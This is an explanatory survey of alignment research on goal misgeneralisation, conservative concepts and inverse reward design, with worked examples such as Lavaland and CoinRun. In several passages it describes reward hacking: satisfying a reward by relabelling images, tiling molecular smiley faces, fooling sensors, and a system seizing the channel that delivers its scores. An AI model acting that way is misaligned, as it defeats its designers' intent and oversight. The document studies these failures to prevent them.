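Armstrong thinks that a safe learner must extend its concepts well, and that keeping them narrow is not enough. He calls this concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. This is needed when features that used to occur together no longer do, which Armstrong calls model splintering.

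In his happy-faces test, the training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The learner then gets images in which the word and the expression conflict. It could satisfy its reward by writing "happy" on a picture of someone miserable. To pass the test, it has to detect that the two features no longer match and produce both possible interpretations of the reward.

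His case for extrapolation begins with the fact that no training set covers the situations a powerful AI could create. A system becomes more capable as its model of the world improves, and a goal defined in terms of the old model may then go badly wrong. The system has to apply "human flourishing" to futures that no teacher has labelled. The most specific hypothesis would exclude nearly all of these futures, including the good ones.

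Armstrong also points out that people have extended concepts successfully. Physicists kept a recognisable concept of energy when relativity replaced Newton's theory, and the statement that all men are created equal eventually led to votes for women. But some of these successes depended on circumstances. He says human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear, and that they would be harder to define if Neanderthals were still alive.

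A third part of the argument is about how hard it is to find the right candidate. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the goal that fits best is "produce videos like these". The goal "make actual people happy" fits less well, but a system with a good model of the world should find it far more readily than a goal about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong strongly believes this but has not proved it. He thinks getting the right candidate onto the list is harder than choosing it, which would make realisability the main problem.

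A human can then choose from the list, though Armstrong regards this as a stopgap for present systems. A system could also combine the candidates conservatively, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one plan scores 100 on one candidate and 0.01 on the other, while a second plan scores 5 on both. The first plan has the higher average, about 50 against 5, but its logarithms add up to 0 and the second plan's to 3.2. The system therefore prefers the second plan, which is reasonably good on both candidates.

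Armstrong and colleagues applied the approach to CoinRun, using an algorithm called ACE from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. The agent first trained as usual, with the coin at the right-hand end of each level. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and ACE compared the agent's observations there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. This produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could look at one picture for each candidate and pick the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen reward.

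| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The researchers describe the last result as more than a four-fold improvement, because the ACE agent beats the script by 16.2 points and the standard agent beats it by 3.6. The gain is smaller when measured by missed coins, which fell from 41 per cent to 28. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also had 100,000 steps of practice on levels with moved coins, so some of the gain may come from that. Still, its goal does seem to have changed. In one level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. The evidence comes from a single game, and the algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily find out why it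 worked.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Armstrong how a system would exclude absurd candidate goals. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, grows longer almost every day, so every day is new in at least that respect. A person's past behaviour fits "I want a high bank balance" and "I want a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and then a low one" equally well. Once the blockchain reaches that length, no conservative mixture can help, because the two goals have nothing in common. If the system averages them, they cancel out and it becomes indifferent.

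Armstrong conceded that conservative combination is a placeholder for a full method and doesn't work for directly opposed values. His main reply was that human values rarely flip for no reason, and that people would say they didn't want their own to flip. A system could use both facts to rule out candidate objectives that flip this way. This is a reasonable answer to the blockchain example, but it depends on a prior belief about human values. The learner still needs an inductive bias that is right in much less obvious cases.

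### When the separating examples are rare

DivDis and ACE both need data from the new situation. Another approach searches the training environment for the few levels where the rival goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows why such levels can have little effect on ordinary training even when some are included.

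A mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is in the top left corner in all but a small fraction α of them. Each maze is scored from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each maze where the cheese is elsewhere and nothing in the rest, so its average score is within α of the best possible. In practice, training stops when the average is within some tolerance ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop with a mouse that ignores the cheese. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of the training mazes, that mouse loses at most 0.01 points on average. If the cheese is usually elsewhere in deployment, the same mouse may lose nearly all the available points.

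The remedy uses regret, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce that maximum. If the agent can see the whole maze, a perfect policy has zero regret on every level. An agent within ε of this ideal has an expected regret of at most ε on every level, however rare the level was at the start. It will therefore do almost as well as possible on any mixture of these levels.

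An adversary that looks for the lowest scores would work less well than one that looks for the highest regret. It would keep choosing mazes with no route to the cheese, where every policy scores zero. The regret on such a maze is zero, because no policy could have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games, varying the share of levels that separate the two goals from 10 per cent down to 0.001 per cent. Ordinary training failed in two of the games until that share reached about 10 per cent, and in the third until about 1 per cent, so the 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is not enough in every game. The regret-based methods keep a stock of high-regret levels and train on them repeatedly, and the more advanced one also makes random edits to those levels. In the game with the cheese in the corner, agents trained with any of these methods learned the right goal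 with 1 per cent of separating levels. The best combination succeeded in all three games at every share above zero tested.

That combination relied on a separate program, which a real system would lack, to solve each maze and find the best possible score. Without such a program, the method has to use the agent's own highest score on the level. In the game with keys and chests, this made the more advanced method do worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom did well on the separating levels by chance, so its highest score there was low and its regret looked small.

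If the training environment contains no separating levels, a method that only replays levels can't find any. The editing method still succeeded in this case, but only when its edits could turn an ordinary level into a separating one. The theory also assumes that the reward is reliable on these rare levels. A maze program can always check whether the mouse has reached the cheese, but a human teacher may never have thought about the unusual case and may label it wrongly.

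## Conservative concepts for powerful optimisers: the screwdriver and burrito proposal

Teachers can't label unusual cases they don't think of. Someone teaching a machine about burritos, for example, wouldn't think to include one laced with radioactive iodine and mark it "no". In the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky proposed on Arbital that a system should do without such labels by staying close to the examples marked "yes". In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues list this as one of eight research problems for systems far more capable than those of the time.

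### Neither the simplest concept nor the smallest

In the agenda's example, a system sees detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and must then make a screwdriver. The simplest concept that separates the two groups may also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to produce. The smallest concept that fits is a list of the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The system cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it would report that it can't make a screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues want a concept between these two, which would lead the system to make a fairly average screwdriver.

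Yudkowsky's version has five burritos and five other objects. The concept must include a sixth burrito that differs from the first five in its exact molecules, but not one that contains botulinum toxin. If a teacher labels a burrito containing botulinum "no", the system might exclude only botulinum and still accept ricin. A conservative system instead learns a narrow concept from the good burritos. Because none of them contains poison, the concept excludes even poisons that the teacher never thought of. It may exclude a harmless new filling for the same reason.

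The proposal has no formula for trading simplicity against size, and the right balance depends on how many examples there are. A reader of Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* doubted that a list of four primes is more complex than a rule that has to define "prime". But a list of 10,000 scans is far longer than any sensible description of a screwdriver, so a preference for simplicity rules out memorising the scans.

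Taylor and colleagues explain why standard methods don't produce a conservative concept. If a system makes whatever object its classifier is most confident about, it tends to make odd objects that the classifier misjudges. Another method trains a generator to make objects that a second network can't tell from the real examples. This standard may be too strict, because the second network can detect differences that the system can't remove, such as a slightly different shade of paint. A system could also reduce the examples to a few important features and copy only those, but the network that extracts the features can also miss important differences.

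### Why search finds the exceptions

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the designs a learned concept accepts is not a usable screwdriver. If a planner draws N accepted designs independently, the chance that they include at least one such error is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

| Designs compared | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

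A tester who examines 1,000 random designs will therefore probably find nothing wrong, while a planner that compares 100,000 will have about ten bad ones to choose from.

The planner will choose a bad design only if it scores better than all the good ones. If the score is unrelated to the error, the chosen design is bad one time in 10,000, as with a random pick. But suppose the planner minimises cost, usable screwdrivers cost at least £1, and the bad ones are tiny and cost 5p. The planner then picks a tiny one whenever its candidates include one, which is 99.995 per cent of the time. The risk therefore depends on how common errors are among the top-scoring designs, where they can be very common even if they are rare overall.

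Candidates in a real search are rarely independent. If the 100,000 designs were 100 minor variations on each of 1,000 basic ones, and each variation shared the faults of its original, the chance of an error would be only 9.5 per cent. But a search that keeps the cheapest design and shrinks it a little further each time could reach a tiny screwdriver after a few dozen steps.

Errors can be expected to score well because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed, optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables often pushes the others to extreme values. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* applies this to an early proposal by Bill Hibbard, who suggested teaching an AI to make people smile by training it on pictures of smiling faces. Making each face as small as possible produces the largest number of them, so Yudkowsky predicted a universe full of molecular smiley faces.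 In a reply quoted in Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories*, Hibbard objected that a superintelligent system would recognise expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecular picture for a smile. But a system can tell the two apart and still have no evidence that the difference matters to its teacher.

Sending a model enough requests can expose rare failures, even without an optimiser looking for them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Each request has a small probability pᵢ of getting a harmful answer, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A few requests with unusually high probabilities often account for much of this risk. The researchers extrapolated from the ten riskiest requests in a small test to the riskiest in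 a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Bizarre solutions of the smiley-face kind have not become more common as AI has improved. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suggests that they were very common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and are fairly uncommon in language models, and lists scale, imitation of humans and newer training objectives as possible explanations. If imitation is the cause, language models are already somewhat conservative, because they begin by doing what people do.

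### Causes, plans and questions

A concept that covers only a narrow set of photographs could still include a poisoned burrito, since a poisoned one can look exactly like a safe one. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to draw the boundary around the causes of the images, which are the burritos themselves as represented in the system's model of the world.

Making a system learn about causes is hard. Taylor and colleagues imagine training one to put food in a room, with labels that depend on a camera, a set of scales and a person who presses a button. A sandwich satisfies all three, but a printed picture of a sandwich and a rock of the right weight might too. More sensors would help for a while. In an anecdote on Arbital, a robot that had learned to recognise a block in a slot held the block where it only looked to the cameras as if it was in the slot. Adding data on the robot's joint positions apparently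 fixed this.

A capable system might find a way to fool every sensor at once, so Taylor and colleagues suggest that it should describe the world by features that predict future observations. For example, a picture of a sandwich would look flat if the camera moved. This fails if the system plugs its sensors into a virtual world where the sandwich looks real from every angle. Just before it plugged them in, its observations would still differ from those of a room with a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggest using this difference, but they had not worked out how.

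Conservative planning applies the same idea to methods. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people normally do, rather than build nanomachines to assemble one. If it had learned from human players how to move a box across a room in a game, it would walk even if it could fly. This provides a second line of defence when the goal is flawed, because a plan that satisfies the goal by dismantling stars has steps unlike anything in the examples.

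Familiar methods can still do great harm. Yudkowsky gives the example of a system whose goal is to make humans smile and which, because it is conservative, gives them heroin instead of inventing a new drug. Familiar methods can also be worse than new ones, and a planner confined to them may lose to a competitor that isn't.

For this reason Yudkowsky also considered having the system flag an unusual step and ask the user before taking it. If the nanomachine was the way to make a burrito with the fewest side effects, the user could approve it. This works only if the user understands the step well enough to judge it.

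Taylor and colleagues also suggest defining the concept as the cases that are unambiguously positive. In Aldo's case, these are the eight days that all six surviving rules accept. As in the number example, a rule that merely lists the training examples would leave no new case unambiguously positive, so the system has to ignore such rules but still identify others that a teacher might plausibly have meant.

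Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* explains why asking about borderline cases isn't enough. A tank detector that has learned to detect brightness instead of tanks would ask the user about images of intermediate brightness. The user would say that these meaningless images are not tanks, and the detector would learn to accept only very bright images. It would be better to look for a second concept that also fits the training examples. One test is to generate random cases that the learned concept accepts and check whether another network can distinguish them from the real examples. If it can, the real examples have something in common that the concept leaves out.

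### A penalty on volume

The alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a way to build narrowness into training. His classifier can answer "unknown", and V is the share of all possible inputs to which it gives any other answer. Training minimises

errors on the labelled examples + complexity of the classifier + penalty on V

The complexity term prevents the classifier from memorising its examples, and the penalty on V prevents it from extending a label to everything on one side of a line. The classifier may leave out a single odd example because including it would add too much volume. As similar examples accumulate, the error from leaving them out grows until including them is worthwhile.

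V is hard to measure. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 72,000 digits. Almost every random image looks like static, so sampling would detect a concept that accepts static but could not distinguish "cats" from "cats and dogs". Cats also make up such a tiny share of possible images that the penalty has to magnify that share to have any effect.

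V is easy to calculate for some classifiers. If a decision tree answers "dog" when a single grey pixel is brighter than 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and "unknown" otherwise, it accepts 55 of 256 values. A neural network has no such list of conditions. Turner's preferred solution is to compress each image into a few learned features and search that smaller space for the surface where the classifier stops answering "unknown". Finding the surface is nearly enough to estimate V, because in 20 dimensions less than a millionth of a ball's volume lies in the inner half of its radius. But an exhaustive search is impractical even there, since a grid with ten points along each of 20 axes has 10²⁰ points. Compression can also map a strange object to the same place as an ordinary one, and then no boundary in the smaller space can separate them.

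### Is it only a heavier penalty on false positives?

A reader of Yudkowsky's entry asked whether a conservative concept was just a classifier trained hard to avoid false positives. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is in some sense meant to avoid them, so a proposal has to specify how. Penalising known errors more heavily doesn't help to choose between concepts that make none, as in the example of the seven labelled numbers.

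The reader was partly right, because the volume penalty is in effect a penalty on false positives. It treats every possible input as a very weak negative example, including inputs nobody has labelled. Conservatism differs from ordinary error-weighting in where the negative examples come from.

Another comment suggested that classifiers trained on adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool them, might become conservative automatically. Taylor and colleagues had doubts about such training because the networks they knew of could still be fooled by new adversarial examples after training on many, and because people may find it hard to label weird examples correctly. A further comment on Yudkowsky's entry said that machine-learning researchers would treat the idea as ambiguity detection or KWIK learning until someone made it more concrete.

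### Narrow in which description?

Counting the cases a concept accepts requires a list of possible cases, which depends on how the system describes the world. Suppose the system records a burrito's weight, in whole grams from 1 to 1,000, and the amount of toxin in it. The good examples all weigh between 201 and 300 grams and contain no toxin, but the preference for simplicity allows the concept only one condition.

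| Toxin recorded as | Cases accepted by "201 to 300 grams" | Cases accepted by "no toxin" |
|---|---|---|
| Present or absent | 200 | 1,000 |
| One of 1,000 levels, starting at zero | 100,000 | 1,000 |

With the first description, the narrower concept is the one about weight, which allows poison. With the second description of the same burritos, the narrower concept is the one that excludes poison.

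If the rule could include both conditions, it would accept fewer cases than either condition alone under both descriptions, so the choice of scale would no longer matter. But a system that doesn't record toxin can't form a rule that excludes it. And a system that records everything, down to the position of each molecule, needs a way to select which of its many features should be used in a simple concept.

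*Learning a concept using only positive examples* proposes comparing the system's output with a "natural" distribution to avoid the need for labelled negatives. In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, Armstrong (2017) describes how a system might game such a comparison. It could fill its burritos with nanomachines that remove some of the carbon-12 atoms, which would make an odd set of burritos count as less unnatural. Taylor objected that nanomachines are very unnatural in a burrito. Armstrong agreed, but answered that the comparison allows for some burritos with metal in them. A comparison that relies on a coarse feature like "contains metal" can therefore miss how unusual an output is.

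A conservative concept would also have to stay narrow through model splintering, which Armstrong illustrated on AXRP with the ether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light but no longer believe exists. A concept defined narrowly in the old description of the world may not be narrow once that description changes.

### Could training make the safeguard unnecessary?

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop RLHF, questioned whether conservatism needed separate work. His first suggestion, in a comment on Arbital (Christiano, 2016), was that the system should consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make the object most likely to be one. For Aldo's six rules, this gives the same result as unanimity, since the days most likely to suit him are those that all six accept.

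Yudkowsky doubted that the two approaches were the same in general. If the good examples are fresh burritos and the bad ones are stale, a mixture of simple concepts might favour freshness without limit, and the system would then make something very unlike any burrito in the examples. He conceded that a system that considers a wide enough range of hypotheses might include one in which a burrito can be too fresh, which could make the mixture conservative.

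Three days later Christiano distinguished two situations. In one, the designers hope that the AI extends "burrito" to new cases as they intended, which he regarded as hopeless. In the other, a burrito is defined as whatever some judging process would accept, given enough time, and people can run that process. The system then trains on its own products. If it makes a tiny burrito, the process gives that burrito a low score, so unusual cases missing from the original examples get labels as soon as the system produces them. A system that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" earns high scores by keeping to it, so nobody has to program it to be conservative.

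Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed an incorruptible judge. The system might seize the channel that delivers its scores, or use a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about. He thought it much simpler to generalise cautiously from sample burritos than to define an ideal judge that could detect every poison.

Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the producer. If the judge checks 1 per cent of the burritos and uses 50 times the producer's resources on each, it adds only 50 per cent to the total resources used. It can also examine each step of a plan before the system acts, and look at the computation that produced the plan. He believed some strategy of this kind would work, but called finding it the biggest open problem for his approach.

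Random checks help correct common faults but are poor at preventing rare disasters. If one burrito in 10,000 is poisonous and the judge checks one in 100, the judge will miss about 99 of the 100 poisonous burritos in a million. That is acceptable during training, when nobody eats the food. Once people eat the burritos, the judge would have to check every one, or the system would already need to be almost perfectly reliable.

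The argument was part of a wider disagreement. In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano preferred to turn nearly all such safeguards into learning problems, partly because hand-written solutions have usually done worse than learned ones. He thought experiments could settle which safeguards would be hard to learn. Yudkowsky worried mainly that the answer might not come in time. A small system might seem to have learned a concept perfectly because its test cases resembled its training cases, and any flaw might not show until a mistake was catastrophic. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel. Language-model developers have mostly taken Christiano's approach, since in RLHF a reward model judges the system's own outputs.

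### Dangerous cases inside a narrow concept

Narrowing a concept lowers its error rate, but not necessarily to zero. Suppose conservatism makes errors a thousand times rarer, so that one accepted design in ten million is bad. A planner that compares 100,000 designs now has only a 1 per cent chance of finding a bad one. If it compares 100 million, the chance is back to 99.995 per cent. Searching a thousand times more designs therefore cancels the gain in safety, unless the remaining errors score no better than good designs.

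Excluding bad solutions one by one as they are found has a similar weakness, because each fix leaves another extreme solution available. In an example from Arbital, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room because more water scores higher. Its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other machines that carry the water. Even if the goal gives no credit for extra water once the cauldron is full, the machine may still build helpers to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

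Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen to conservatism too. He hoped the idea might be simple enough to have no loopholes, but he thought that even a simple, narrow concept might contain a few dangerous cases, which a strong search would find. One possible remedy is to treat a case as unusual if it is the only one inside the boundary with some special property that the search is looking for. But every planned event is special in at least one way, because the system has planned it, so this rule might exclude everything.

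Taylor and colleagues write that it is unclear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, and whether concepts that match human intuitions about caution, but are neither the smallest nor the simplest possible, form a natural kind (a category with some real unity). If they don't, no general rule will give the right boundary, and designers will have to decide separately for screwdrivers and burritos which differences from the examples are harmless.

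## Reading a reward function as evidence: the Lavaland robot

Some designers write a reward function themselves instead of teaching one by example. They still write it with particular situations in mind, and it can go wrong in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written function as evidence about what its designer wants, much as a learner treats labels.

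In the Lavaland example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and the target. The robot then encounters a map with lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward function gives it a weight of zero, and a robot that takes the function literally drives straight across it.

A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on every training map. Alice therefore had no reason to write that function instead, and the zero she assigned to lava is not evidence of what she thinks of it.

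### What the training map can and cannot show

The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Call the weights that Alice wrote w̃ and the ones she really wants w*. The observation model gives the probability that she would write w̃ for the training map M:

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ stands for the average feature totals of the routes that the robot takes on M when it follows w̃. The formula makes Alice more likely to write a function if it leads to behaviour she really likes on the training map. The number β sets how good a designer the robot assumes she is. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate w after seeing what she wrote:

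P(w* = w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every function she could have written.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. The robot loses a point for each step, and the reward function Alice wrote sends it over the dirt. If she wants no penalty for grass, then by her own preferences the grass route scores −4 and the dirt route −6. If she wants to subtract an extra point for each grass square, the grass route scores −8 and the dirt route still scores −6. Let β be 1, and suppose half the functions she could have written lead over the dirt and half over the grass. The probability that she writes one leading over the dirt is then 88 per cent if she wants the grass penalty and 12 per cent if she doesn't. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the robot saw her function,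 the probability that she wants the penalty is now 88 per cent.

Lava also has three candidate weights, −10, 0 and +10, which are equally likely at the start. Neither training route touches lava, so the lava weight changes neither the exponential nor Z(w), and each candidate keeps its probability of one third.

On a new map, the straight route has five squares, one of them lava, and the detour has nine squares of dirt.

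| Lava weight | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0, as written | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | 5 | −9 |
| Average of the three | −5 | −9 |
| Worst of the three | −15 | −9 |

The literal robot takes the straight route. So does a robot that maximises average reward across the candidates, because this is the same as planning with the average weight, which is zero. The uncertainty affects the choice only if the robot is risk-averse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour. Other designs apply this form of pessimism to models of the world as well as to rewards.

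Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the robot scores both routes relative to the straight one. The straight route then gets 0 under every candidate, and the detour gets +6, −4 and −14. The same route still scores higher under each candidate as before, but the detour now has the worse worst case, so the robot crosses the lava. Of the three reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared, the best was the average behaviour in training, which makes the robot fall back on routes like those from training. They suspect it did well because the test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

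### Four versions of Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on small grid maps. Lava covered 5 per cent of each test map and none of the training map, and they counted the runs in which the robot touched it. There were four versions:

- **A lava feature.** The robot has a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava, but the training map gives no evidence about the lava weight.
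- **Two sensors.** Both sensors identify the terrain correctly in training. Lava then looks like grass to one and like the target to the other, so a robot that trusts the wrong sensor heads for it.
- **Raw readings.** Each square gives the robot 50 numbers, and nothing in them is labelled as lava. Alice fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- **A classifier.** Alice trains a program to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attaches her rewards to the labels. Lava always gets a wrong label.

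Inverse reward design reliably kept the robot away from lava when it had a lava feature or two sensors, and did about as well on raw readings. Many linear rewards fit the training behaviour as well as Alice's does. Some of them heavily penalise readings like those from lava, so the worst case for a lava square is bad even though nobody has defined lava.

Every method did much worse with the classifier. The literal robot's map often had at least one lava square that the classifier had misclassified as the target. Inverse reward design also did worse because it had to work from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the readings.

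The robot in these tests worked from a limited sample of candidate rewards. Scoring each step by its worst candidate was much more robust than scoring the whole route by a single worst candidate. The stepwise method needs only one candidate that penalises lava, whereas the whole-route method needs one that penalises every doubtful kind of square.

The method assumes realisability, meaning that some weighted sum of the features the robot records matches what Alice wants. If the robot recorded each terrain only by its colour, as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would. Computing Z(w) also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan a route for every reward function Alice might have written. In a faster approximation, the robot infers her reward as if she had demonstrated the training route β times. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping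 in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) still lists the computation needed for planning and the simplified assumptions as obstacles to using the method in complex settings.

The problem remains in newer work. *RDA* (2026) describes systems that write the reward function themselves from a designer's instruction, looking for the function whose resulting behaviour best matches the instruction in a given environment. A function chosen this way can still assign the wrong reward to anything absent from that environment.

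### Asking the designer

The robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. If Alice's true weight for the unfamiliar square were +10, the detour would lose her 14 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would avoid just as it avoids lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this problem.

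*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turned reward design into a series of choices between reward functions. For example, Alice is building a flight-shopping assistant. It picks the right flight in training, a $7 non-stop one, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight is best. The new method offers her two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and another that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the one she wants most, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

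In simulations, small questions like this gave better results on new problems than the original method after as few as five answers. But the questions all concern a single training environment. If that environment contains no lava, the answers can't reveal the lava weight, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge.

The designer therefore has to see new environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot search a large collection of possible environments for the one that would be most informative about the true reward. These tend to be cases where the current reward fails, and the designer revises it to handle them. In a simplified driving task, where a car had to merge into the left lane, this improved behaviour in unseen environments faster. But the collection has to include something like the eventual surprise, so the search would still miss lava that nobody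 put into the simulator.

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot collects the environments it meets in use, asks the designer about them in batches, and plans cautiously in the meantime. With ten maps in a batch, one question was enough to identify the true reward, but the designer had to answer it separately for each map. When each batch introduced features the robot had never seen, it needed about 40 answers instead of ten.

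Until it had those answers, the cautious robot earned much less than one that maximised the average. On some maps it stayed near its starting point instead of going to the goal, a problem known as blindness to success. Nearly all of this loss disappeared once the robot had learned the reward. But the answers came from a program with access to the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have. Liampas also warns that an extreme penalty on uncertainty could make a robot choose a harmful action whose reward is certain over a good one whose reward is uncertain.

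### When a push fits none of the hypotheses

People can also correct a robot by pushing it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body because it is too close. The robot has hypotheses about distance from the table but none about distance from people. Her push happens to move the arm down a little, so a standard learner infers that she wants it nearer the table. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent the mistake, because the robot divides all its probability among the hypotheses it has and leaves none for the possibility that they are all wrong.

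Bobu and colleagues noticed that such a push is an inefficient way to lower an arm. Their robot works out the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which a person can push. In a simplified case with two directions, down and sideways, someone who wants the arm lower pushes down with a force of 1 and accidentally sideways with 0.5. The squared force is 1.25 for the actual push and 1 for the smallest push needed, so the score is 4. If the person instead pushes sideways with a force of 4 and down with a force of 1, the score is 0.06.

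To interpret the scores, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people whose purpose they knew. From these the robot can estimate p, the probability that a push concerns a feature it knows about. It then learns in proportion:

new weights = old weights − α p (features after the push − features as planned)

The weights here are costs, and α sets how fast the robot learns. If p is 1, this is the standard rule. If p is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push and keeps its old objective.

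The user study had 12 participants, who corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot had no hypotheses about the feature that needed correcting, the cautious method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the standard one (p = 0.001). In the other half, caution made no significant difference (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. The sample is small, and ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds.

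The robot still doesn't learn what the woman wanted, and it may go on moving too close to her. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone should stop and ask when no hypothesis explains the person's input. They also extended the method to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm from start to finish. When 12 people steered a cup away from a laptop, which the robot's hypotheses covered, ten of the demonstrations produced high confidence in the right objective. The robot had low confidence in every objective when they steered the cup away from their own bodies, which its hypotheses didn't cover.

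The method failed when a feature unknown to the robot was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some demonstrations that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that the aim was to avoid the laptop. Larger hypothesis classes make this more likely, because some wrong hypothesis will usually fit a single demonstration. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations before it can tell that none of its hypotheses is right.

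### What else could the person have done?

A choice is evidence only in comparison with the alternatives. The Lavaland formula makes an assumption about these alternatives in Z(w), which sums over all the reward functions that Alice could have written. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone using a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry coffee upright. The controls are so awkward that even the person's best attempt spills three quarters of the cup. If the robot assumes that the person could have made any movement, it infers that they wanted to spill the coffee.

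A small calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the person wants to spill either as little or as much as possible, and the robot considers both goals equally likely. Suppose also that each extra quarter of a cup spilled makes the person e times (about 2.7 times) more or less likely to choose an outcome, depending on the goal. In the demonstration, the person spills 75 per cent of the cup.

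| Amounts the robot assumes the person could have spilled | Probability that they wanted to keep the coffee in the cup |
|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 12% |
| 75 or 100%, which is correct | 73% |
| Only 75% | 50% |

The robot becomes fairly confident of the opposite of the truth if it assumes the person had too many alternatives, and keeps its initial belief if it assumes too few. Jonnavittula and Losey prove more generally that, if people always choose the best option available to them, overestimating what a person can do may leave the robot certain of a wrong reward, while underestimating it can at worst make the demonstrations useless. They therefore recommend erring towards a small set of alternatives.

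Waiting for the person to reveal all their options takes too long, because people who are trying to teach avoid their worst ones. If someone can either tilt the cup or turn it over, the robot may have no more than a 29 per cent chance of seeing it turned over even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from the demonstrations themselves, by adding small errors, removing some of the joystick commands, or holding the commands steadier. The person should be capable of all of these. If these alternatives spill more coffee than the demonstration did, the robot can infer that the person was trying not to spill.

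In a study with ten students and three tasks, this method came closer to the true objective than a robot that assumed people could do anything or one that considered only the small errors. The alternatives need tuning, and the right settings may differ between environments.

The advice is about the worst case, and other results are less favourable to it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. Robots that assumed too few alternatives tended to be overconfident and those that assumed too many tended to be underconfident, the reverse of what Jonnavittula and Losey found. This may be because the robots allowed for some randomness in people's choices. An extra alternative almost as good as the chosen one would then make the choice look more like chance, which weakens it as evidence.

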